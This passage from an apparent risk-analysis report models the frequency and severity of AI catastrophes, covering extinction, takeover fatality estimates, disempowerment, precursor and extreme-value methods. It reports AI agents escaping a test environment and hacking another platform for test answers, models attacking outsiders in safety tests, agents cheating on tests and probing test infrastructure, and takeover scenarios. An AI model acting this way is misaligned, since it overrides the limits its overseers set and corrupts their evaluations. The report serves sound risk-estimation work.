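The biological and cyber curves both fall smoothly as the death toll rises. Extinction may not fit this pattern. If AI systems killed everyone, the death toll could only be the size of the world's population, about 8.2 billion. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously has to put a lump of probability, called a point mass, on that exact number. Combining a point mass with a smooth spread of smaller outcomes gives a mixed distribution:

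F(N) = G(N) + λ for N up to 8.2 billion, and F(N) = 0 beyond that.

Here G(N) is the exceedance frequency of catastrophes that leave survivors, and λ is the annual rate of extinction. The same λ appears at every N because an event that kills everyone also kills at least ten people, or at least a million. As N increases, the curve falls, levels off near λ, and then drops to zero just past the world's population.

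### How the shelf changes the biological curve

Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control causes extinction at a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ a year. That is a 0.7% chance by 2100, between the 0.38% that superforecasters gave and the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The table adds this rate to the curve for biological attacks with AI help.

| Deaths, N | Biological attacks alone | With extinction added | Extinction's share |
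|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 10 million | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% |
| 27 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 100 million | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |
| 1 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 99.9% |
| 8.2 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 99.9% |

Up to a million deaths, the change is too small to see. The two parts are equal where 0.0105 × [1 − Φ(z)] = 0.0001, which gives z = 2.345. The death toll at that point is 1,000,000 × e^(1.40 × 2.345), or about 27 million.

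Extinction matters even more for expected deaths. A shelf with a height of 0.0001 a year and a length of 8.2 billion deaths adds 820,000 expected deaths a year. The average epidemic in the fitted curve kills 1,000,000 × e^(1.40²/2), or about 2.7 million people, so 0.0105 epidemics a year add about 28,000, twice Righetti's median of 14,000. Extinction therefore accounts for 97% of expected deaths. It would still account for half if its rate were only 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a 0.025% chance by 2100. Because the combined average depends almost entirely on a guess at the extinction rate, an analyst should report its two parts separately.

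The biological column can't settle whether an engineered epidemic could kill everyone, because the fitted curve is unreliable at death tolls that high.

### The power-law objection

Some people object to the point mass because the sizes of wars and other disasters seem to follow power laws. In one online exchange, a participant gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction. A critic multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. Power-law fits to battle deaths had an average exponent of 1.60, which the critic took to mean that a disaster ten times as large is 10^1.60, or about 40, times rarer. A 6% chance of losing everyone would then imply an impossible 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity.

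The calculation uses 1.60 as the exceedance exponent, but 1.60 is an average of density exponents, so the exceedance exponent is 0.60. Disasters at least ten times as large are then only about four times rarer, and the implied chance is 24%.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports an exponent of 1.53, and its fitted model produces a war as deadly as the Second World War about once in 161 years. That interval can be used to check whether 1.53 is a density exponent or an exceedance exponent. Treating it as a density exponent gives roughly once in 220 years, which is close to the model's figure, while treating it as an exceedance exponent gives once in 500,000 years.

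Other slopes give different answers. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) uses an exceedance exponent of 0.41 for war deaths. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that catastrophes killing 10% of the population have been about a tenth as common as those killing 1%, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

| Basis for the slope | Exceedance exponent | Implied chance of losing a tenth of humanity |
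|---|---|---|
| The critic's reading of the war fits | 1.60 | 239% |
| *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* | 1 | 60% |
| The same war fits, read correctly | 0.60 | 24% |
| Clauset | 0.53 | 20% |
| Hanson | 0.41 | 15% |

None of the other figures is impossible, so the objection is not a proof. It still has some force, because the participant did not believe in a 24% chance either. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity at around one in a thousand. They answered that a superintelligence would kill everyone or no one, and that power laws suit mixtures of many different kinds of disaster better than they suit this one.

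Forecasts give the all-or-nothing view some support. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) collects predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus, updated in September 2023. Forecasters gave AI a 6.16% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of killing at least 95%, so they expected more than half of such catastrophes to end in near extinction. For engineered pathogens, the chances were 1.52% and 0.07%, so they expected about one in 22 to end that way. Metaculus forecasters have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction, because they wouldn't be alive to receive the points, but this should affect the forecasts for both causes.

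The AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament implied a steeper curve, because their median probability for extinction was a quarter of their median for the loss of a tenth of humanity. An exponent of 0.60 predicts the same drop, so their forecasts are consistent with the power law for wars.

### Where a power law has to stop

A power law is compatible with a point mass at extinction. It has no upper limit, so it assigns some frequency to disasters that would kill 16 billion people, though the population is only 8.2 billion. The analyst has to decide how to treat disasters that exceed the population. Counting them all as extinction puts their combined frequency at 8.2 billion deaths, which creates the point mass.

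Hanson compares two answers. With a hard cutoff, every disaster strong enough to kill the whole population does so, and all the frequency beyond that point piles up at extinction. With a soft cutoff, some people are much harder to kill than others, and the number of deaths D follows

1/D = 1/S + 1/T,

where S is the death toll that the power law predicts and T is the total population. If S equals T, half of humanity survives. To leave fewer than 100 people alive, S would have to be about 82 million times the world's population.

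With Hanson's parameters for wars, the annual chance of extinction is roughly one in a thousand under the hard cutoff and less than one in three million under the soft cutoff. The critic in the online exchange also expected the curve to bend downward before the death toll reached the whole population, and thought a straight power law overestimates extinction risk.

The choice of cutoff can differ between pathways. Distance, stockpiles and good health could protect people from an epidemic, so a soft cutoff suits the biological curve. The same things would protect people less from AI systems that searched for survivors, which is a reason to allow a point mass for loss of control even if one rejects it for epidemics.

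### Whether AI would kill only some people

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover could kill many people without causing extinction. It estimates that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. The largest danger is that AI systems would expand industry until the planet became uninhabitable. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually use. AI systems might therefore keep people alive even if they had only a very weak preference for human survival, and the notes give about a 70% chance that such a preference would exist and be strong enough.

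These numbers are guesses, and the notes are labeled low-effort. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%.

Another reply to Redwood Research's notes compares takeover with airliner crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%, because very few combinations of speed and angle would kill about half the passengers. By analogy, the reply argues, a superintelligence would have to fall within a narrow range of abilities and aims to kill half of humanity. A weaker or friendlier one would kill few people, and a stronger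 and hostile one could easily kill everyone.

According to the reply, defenses such as hospitals, armies and power grids keep losses low while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. People would also fight back, which would give an AI system that had begun killing on a large scale a reason to kill everyone left.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because airline passengers are all in the same crash, while people live on every continent in very different conditions. An article in Scientific American describes the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. The point about defenses is more persuasive, though it applies mainly to an AI system that had already defeated every organized opponent.

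The two views lead to differently shaped curves. Suppose AI systems take over at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Redwood Research estimates that a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, which gives the 10⁻⁴ shelf used above. It estimates that the other three quarters would kill about 35% of people on average, so the curve slopes down from as much as 4 × 10⁻⁴ toward the shelf.

The reply's own estimates give a 37% chance that superintelligence will kill more than 1% of humanity and a 29% chance that it will leave at most a tiny remnant alive. Frequency therefore falls by only about a fifth from 82 million deaths to the deaths of nearly everyone, so the line between those points is almost level.

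Expected deaths differ less. At the same takeover rate, Redwood Research's estimates imply about 1.7 million deaths a year, while the reply's estimates, in which a takeover kills 89% of people on average, imply 2.9 million. The takeover rate is uncertain by much more than this difference, so it affects expected deaths more than the dispute over partial extermination does.

### Harm without deaths and harm without an event

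In three quarters of the AI takeovers Redwood Research considers, some people survive but lose control of their future. A takeover that killed nobody wouldn't appear on an F-N curve, which plots frequency against number of deaths.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, which it defines as the loss of meaningful human influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. People could remain numerous and prosperous after such a loss. Many surveys combine the two outcomes. For example, an analyst who plots the AI researchers' 5% median from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* at 8.2 billion deaths has to assume that all of that probability is for extinction.

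Disempowerment may also have no starting date. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. That dependence weakens as AI replaces human labor and judgment. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies that resist replacing people with AI lose to competitors that don't, and the winners use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

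Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Only the absolute form would cause many deaths, and even those deaths might look like decades of rising poverty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the process as a "systemic drift".

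A frequency curve requires countable events. One solution is to choose a threshold, such as the first year in which people could no longer reverse a major decision about AI, and estimate the chance of crossing it. But people might recognize that year only long afterward. The rule of grouping all harm from one release, attack or failure into one event doesn't help, because thousands of separate decisions would together cause the loss of control.

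### Events that can happen only once

Extinction also has no long-run frequency. Someone could in principle watch thousands of chemical sites and count toxic clouds, but nobody can do the same for human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find no cases. A rate of 10⁻⁴ a year is therefore a hazard rate, the chance per year of extinction if it hasn't already happened, and doesn't mean that humanity dies out every 10,000 years. For AI, the rate expresses someone's degree of belief.

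The formula 1 − e^(−λT) still converts this rate into a probability, but λT is no longer the expected number of events, because extinction can happen only once. At 10⁻⁴ a year, λT and the probability by 2100 are nearly equal. At the roughly 3% a year that Soares's estimate implies, λT is 2.2 by 2100, while the probability is 89%. Permanent disempowerment can also happen only once, because a loss of control that people later reversed wouldn't be permanent.

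A death toll also ignores people who would have lived later. On a logarithmic axis, a disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity looks the same as one that kills everyone, but the first leaves about 800,000 survivors. According to *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, such a disaster would be fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Hanson estimates that even a hundred people living close together might eventually rebuild, and that humanity could then return to its present population within 20,000 years.

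Counting future people on the same axis would make its length depend on a forecast of how many people would otherwise be born. If extinction prevented another 100 billion lives, the example's expected loss would rise from 820,000 to about 10.8 million lives a year. If it prevented a trillion, the expected loss would be about 100 million lives a year, even though the evidence about AI would be the same.

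### A second scale, a separate limit or a separate panel

A second scale could measure harms that death counts miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests scoring human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), though this score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more detailed index for culture. It includes how much social time people spend with other people rather than with AI, and how many decisions about what audiences see have meaningful human oversight. Another component divides the diversity of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture, using entropy, a measure of how evenly works are spread across categories. If AI output were spread evenly over four categories and human output over sixteen, the entropies would be 2 and 4 bits, and the score would be 0.5. But AI output spread evenly over all sixteen would score 1 even if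 people had stopped making culture, so this component alone can't measure human influence.

Existing data on loss of control to AI cover only individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes conversations with AI assistants and finds cases in which users seemed to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment also increased over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. These early measurements are useful, but no one knows how to convert them into a rate at which humanity loses control.

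Money is a poor second scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* rates 12 scenarios by severity and by how hard it would be to stop the harm, but it uses economic damage as a proxy for both. Each scenario therefore gets the same dollar figure on both axes, and the second axis adds no information. The analysis does not cover human disempowerment. It puts human extinction, the maximum on its scale, at $550 trillion, which equals only 55 million deaths at $10 million per death.

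Setting a separate limit on the probability of extinction avoids the need to place it on a severity scale. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives limits of 10⁻²⁰ or lower from three obligations to future generations. No evidence about a new technology could show that it met such a standard. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) uses lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number to consider what society should do when estimates exceed an acceptable threshold.

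*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the limit as a trade-off, based on how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It reports a March 2026 Metaculus forecast of about 3 percentage points of extinction risk from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so a limit of 10⁻²⁰ and a limit set by weighing economic benefits could lead to very different decisions.

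For the 2027 graph, a separate panel is the most practical choice. The main graph would show deaths, with and without the extinction shelf. Beside it, on the same vertical scale, one bar would show the range of estimates for extinction and another the range for permanent disempowerment that leaves survivors, so that extinction isn't counted twice. In the takeover example, the central values would be 10⁻⁴ a year for extinction and 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year for disempowerment with survivors. Readers could see that the second is more likely without having to equate it to a number of deaths.

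## Using smaller incidents and past disasters to estimate the tail

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe through any of the three pathways, and a short formula shows how little this proves. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

λ = 3 / T.

Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. Lowering that bound to 0.0105 a year, the rate of epidemics in the biological curve that includes AI help, would take 286 years without a catastrophe.

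The bound is even weaker if the rate has been rising. If it has doubled every six months, the four years are equivalent to about 0.72 years at today's rate, and the upper bound on today's rate is 4.2 a year.

The quiet years are evidence against very high rates, but they barely help to distinguish between low ones. Someone who in 2022 thought rates of 0.5 and 0.005 a year equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 12%. If the two rates were instead 0.005 and 0.0005, the higher one should still get just under 50%. To learn about rates that low, an analyst has to use events that did happen.

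### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the best-developed method for learning from near misses. It set up its precursor program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). A precursor is a smaller incident or near miss that shares early steps with a catastrophe. Analysts enter a real event, such as a power failure at a plant with a broken backup generator, into a computer model of that plant. The model gives the probability that the remaining safety equipment would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. The event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³.

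Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the length of the record gives an estimated accident rate:

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / T.

The highest value on the list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set cables on fire, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems.

The list allows a rough test of the method. The probabilities of the 36 significant precursors between 1969 and the Three Mile Island accident add up to about 0.95, which implies about one core-damage accident in that time, and there was one. The probabilities of the 21 precursors since then add up to 0.11, and no US commercial reactor has had such an accident in that period. The agreement is partly luck, because two events account for 0.7 of the 0.95. The analysts also calculated these probabilities after Three Mile Island, when they knew from the accident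 what to look for.

A precursor's probability matters much more than the number of precursors. US nuclear plants had 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). But low-probability events still deserve attention. The program assigns a probability of only 10⁻³ to a September 1977 event at the Davis-Besse plant, in which a relief valve stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

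### A precursor estimate for AI

Possible precursors to loss of control have already occurred. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in British safety tests.

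Suppose that three more barriers would have to fail before an escape like the one in July killed at least 1,000 people. People would have to fail to stop the agents before they spread (1 in 50), the agents would have to keep acting against human intentions once they had the answers (1 in 20), and their actions would have to cause deaths on that scale (1 in 20). Multiplying these probabilities gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The table adds two less serious kinds of incident, and every number in it is invented.

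| Incident | Number per year | Chance that the remaining barriers fail | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and hack another company | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Agents act against outsiders during a test | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Agents exceed their instructions on the user's own systems | 40 | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The example value for loss of control on the 2027 graph, 1.4 × 10⁻³ a year, is about 18 times as high, even though it refers to far more deaths. Either the invented barriers are too strong, or most of the risk the forecasters estimate comes from future systems and from failures unlike today's incidents.

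Nuclear analysts have long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, but no such records exist for the barriers in this example. Doubling each of the three probabilities would make the first row eight times as large. The barriers may also fail together.

The same calculation works for the cyber pathway. Suppose that once a year, researchers find a critical flaw in software that most websites use, and news of it leaks before most sites have installed the fix. If attackers had a 1 in 10 chance of exploiting the flaw widely in that time, a 1 in 10 chance of causing destruction instead of stealing data, and a 1 in 100 chance of then killing 1,000 people, such flaws would contribute 10⁻⁴ a year, a tenth of the invented cyber curve's value at 1,000 deaths. Not all of this would be marginal risk, because some of the flaws would be found without AI.

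### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Extreme value theory uses the sizes of past losses instead of the barriers that stopped them. An analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps only the losses above it and fits a curve to the excesses. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies to AI:

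P(loss ≥ y, given loss ≥ u) = [1 + ξ(y − u) / β]^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with an exceedance exponent of 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum size.

Suppose that 20 cyberattacks in five years, or four a year, each cost more than $100 million, and that β is $100 million. The table shows the estimated frequency of attacks costing at least $10 billion.

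| ξ | Share of the large attacks that reach $10 billion | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 0.14 |

The highest estimate is about 90 times the lowest. Twenty attacks are too few to choose between the estimates, because the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.45 when ξ is 1. Lowering the threshold would add data, but smaller losses might follow a different pattern from large ones.

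The theory works better when an analyst can generate thousands of observations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, used it to forecast how often language models would do something harmful after release. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request still has some small probability of complying. Jones and colleagues measured this probability p for each of a few hundred to a thousand requests, and used the ten highest values to predict the highest among tens of thousands. They converted each p to a score,

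ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assumed that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

For example, suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 has a probability of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 has a probability of 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests would probably have seen no harmful answer.

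The method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Jones and colleagues also compared it with a lognormal fitted to all the data. Their method's predictions of how often requests would exceed a given probability were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the lognormal's by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The lognormal mostly underestimated how often the worst cases occur. The biological curve may understate the worst cases too, because its steep fall above 10 million deaths comes from a lognormal, though epidemics may not behave like language models.

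The method does not yet account for attackers who change their requests in response to the model, because Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source. They also forecast what models write or choose, so estimating deaths would still require estimates for every later step in the pathway to harm.

### What past disasters suggest about the slope

Records of past wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks include death tolls on a scale missing from AI incident records. They suggest how quickly frequency might fall as severity rises, but they can't show how often AI will cause a catastrophe.

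Researchers disagree about the slope even when they use the same data. Roberts and Turcotte fitted a power law to 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 and got a density exponent of 1.4. Newman got 1.8 from the same wars with a different statistical method. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found 2.4 for more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Subtracting one from each density exponent gives the exceedance exponent. The table shows the results of applying each exceedance exponent to the invented cyber curve, which has 10⁻³ attacks a year that kill at least 1,000 people.

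| Record | Exceedance exponent | Implied frequency of attacks killing 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, Roberts and Turcotte | 0.4 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same wars, Newman | 0.8 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The third row comes from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as frequent, at about 0.002 a year. That ratio does not hold below 1%. It would imply 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but the record has only 0.08. Extrapolating from the rates at 0.1% and 1% would have put events that kill at least 10% at 0.005 a year, two and a half times too high.

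Exponents can also drift. The exceedance exponent for terrorist attacks has moved between about 0.75 and 1.75 over the decades. The deadliest attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. If an attack that deadly happens once in 50 years, extrapolation implies that an attack would kill all of humanity once in 3 million years with the lower exponent and once in 9 trillion years with the higher one. Neither figure is informative, because the extrapolation extends more than six orders of magnitude beyond the data.

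The choice of distribution matters as much as the exponent. A lognormal fits the war data about as well as a power law. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits up to 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years for conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction is zero, and the 95th percentile is about 5%. The generalized Pareto gives 0.035%. The 5% estimate can't be right, because at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out before 2000.

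The author also fitted ordinary power laws to different parts of the data. Using roughly the worse half of all years gives an annual probability of extinction of about 10⁻⁴, while using only the worst 32 years gives 9 × 10⁻¹². The author prefers the second estimate because it uses the years closest to extinction, but even the worst of those years killed only about 1% of humanity. New weapons could also make the far tail unlike anything in the record. It is still disputed whether extinction from AI belongs on a power law at all.

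A reasonable rule for AI is to extrapolate only to events 10 or 100 times as large as the largest one observed, and to show curves with several different slopes. Estimates for larger events depend mostly on the choice of formula.

### The quality of AI incident data

Records of AI incidents don't yet support even that much. The AI Incident Database has 1,000 or more cases, but they cover very different harms, and it includes only those that someone noticed and reported. Developers publish accounts of misuse they have detected, but these mostly describe selected cases, and an analyst can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the number of attempts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, is closer to a list of precursors. It contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it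 deceived people. An analyst would still have to estimate each case's chance of leading to mass harm.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many times they ran each model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

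These rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on hacking tests. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, another in 3.4% of successful attempts, and Kouremetis's own in 37.1% of passes. Part of the difference comes from the denominators, since a model that rarely passes can cheat in most of its passes and still have a low cheating rate across all its attempts.

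Recording many cheats doesn't make the rate of catastrophes any easier to estimate. Suppose a model performs a million tasks a day and cheats in 0.8% of them, or 2.9 million times a year. If none of these cheats leads to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per cheat is 3 divided by 2.9 million, or about one in a million. Multiplying this by the number of cheats gives an upper bound of three catastrophes a year, the same bound we would get from one year without a catastrophe and no data on cheating.

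### When small events mislead

Missing reports can distort the slope of the curve as well as the total. Suppose that 900 AI incidents cost between $1 million and $10 million, 90 cost between $10 million and $100 million, and 10 cost more. The exceedance exponent is 1. If the public learns of 1% of the least expensive group, 10% of the middle group and all of the most expensive group, the record contains 9, 9 and 10 incidents, and the exponent appears to be about 0.22. Extrapolating from $100 million to $100 billion would then overestimate the frequency of incidents costing more than $100 billion about 200-fold. If companies instead hid their worst incidents and reported the minor ones, the extrapolation would underestimate that frequency.

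Small incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes. At the chemical site, better handrails would prevent many minor injuries without making the toxic cloud any less likely. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects the opposite view, which has some evidence behind it. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA. This makes cheating a plausible warning sign for loss of control. But the finding can't be used to estimate deaths from the number of deleted files, and it has little bearing on the risk that a person uses AI to start an epidemic.

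Extrapolating from smaller losses fails if harm appears only after a system crosses a critical point. In Perrier's model, losses are zero until a parameter such as computing power or autonomy exceeds a critical value, then jump to a very high level. If the parameter's yearly values follow a bell curve and the critical value is three standard deviations above the average, the parameter exceeds it in 0.13% of years. If the average then rises by two standard deviations, that becomes 16% of years, about 120 times as many, without any smaller losses beforehand. Perrier doesn't test the model on real systems or settle what the parameter should measure, so the model shows only that the risk of large losses can be high even when no small ones have been recorded.

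When defenses improve after small events, old data overstate the current risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 40 significant precursors in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one between 2000 and 2023. Extrapolating from the 1970s would have predicted about four a year indefinitely. The true decline may have been even steeper, because the program's early screening rules probably missed some events.

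AI developers can also learn from incidents, but their fixes may not last as long as a mechanical fix such as a better valve. When Kouremetis gave models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat, their cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. A precursor estimate that treated the whole drop as a reduction in risk would leave out the risk from this new kind of cheating.

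## Making the curve depend on capability and date

An AI curve can go out of date much faster than the nuclear data of the 1970s did, and it can understate the current risk instead of overstating it. Suppose an analyst draws the biological curve in January 2027 using the rate without AI help, 0.0015 epidemics a year. At the start of September, AI crosses the two capability thresholds that raise the rate to 0.0105. By December the curve is too low by a factor of seven at every death toll. The average rate for the year is 0.0045, which is not the rate on any day.

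Capability can change this quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. The next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

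### Conditional and dated curves

A capability-conditional curve, F(N | c), gives the expected number of events per year with N or more deaths if AI systems have capability level c. It makes no claim about when they will have it. A dated curve, F(N, t), gives the expected number in year t, whatever AI can do by then. To get the dated curve, we weight each conditional curve by the probability of its capability level and add up the results:

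F(N, t) = Σ P(c, t) × F(N | c).

P(c, t) is the probability that AI is at capability level c in year t. The table uses invented probabilities for two levels, below and above the biological thresholds.

| Year | Chance that AI is above both thresholds | Epidemics per year | F(1 million) | F(10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0.0033 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2028 | 50% | 0.0060 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
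| 2029 | 80% | 0.0087 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

For 2027 the calculation is (0.8 × 0.0015) + (0.2 × 0.0105) = 0.0033. Almost two thirds of that comes from the 20% chance that AI is above the thresholds. This figure is an average, and the true rate in this model is either 0.0015 or 0.0105, so an analyst should publish the conditional curves along with the dated one. Readers who disagree about how fast AI is improving can then use their own probabilities without revising the biological estimates.

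The probabilities in the table may be too high, because forecasters expected few novices to succeed in a repeat of the Active Site trial even in 2030.

Adding capability levels can change the curve's shape as well as its height, because even a small chance of a much more dangerous capability can raise the curve substantially at high death tolls. If 2029 had a 10% chance of Righetti's case in which attackers also find more dangerous viruses, and the chance of the ordinary higher level fell from 80% to 70%, the number of epidemics per year would rise by only 3%, but F(10 million) would rise by about three quarters.

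### Rates that change over a period

When the rate λ changes over time, we add up the rate over the whole period to get the expected number of events, Λ:

Λ = ∫ λ(t) dt, and P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−Λ).

For the three years in the table, Λ is 0.0033 + 0.0060 + 0.0087 = 0.018, so the chance of at least one epidemic is 1.8%. Using the 2027 rate for all three years would give 1.0%, and using the 2029 rate would give 2.6%.

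If a rate starts at λ₀ and doubles every d years, then over T years

Λ = λ₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1).

A rate of 0.002 a year that doubles every six months gives Λ = 0.022 over two years, more than five times the 0.004 that a constant rate of 0.002 would give. More than half of the risk falls in the last six months, so a probability over a period needs a start date and an end date. "About 0.6% a year" is a correct average for the three years in the table, but it doesn't show the 2.6-fold rise over that time.

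When nobody knows the rate and the uncertainty lasts for the whole period, the analyst should calculate the probability separately for each possible case and then average the probabilities. For example, there might be a 10% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a 90% chance that the rate is zero. The chance of catastrophe over 20 years is then 0.1 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 8.6%. Using the average rate of 0.01 a year would give 18%, which is too high because the risk can't exceed the 10% chance that AI is hard to control. In the biological example, the two methods give almost the same answer because the rates are so low.

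### From benchmark scores to risk

A conditional curve needs a measurable definition of c. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are the most common choice, but a benchmark score is not a probability of harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to convert scores into probabilities.

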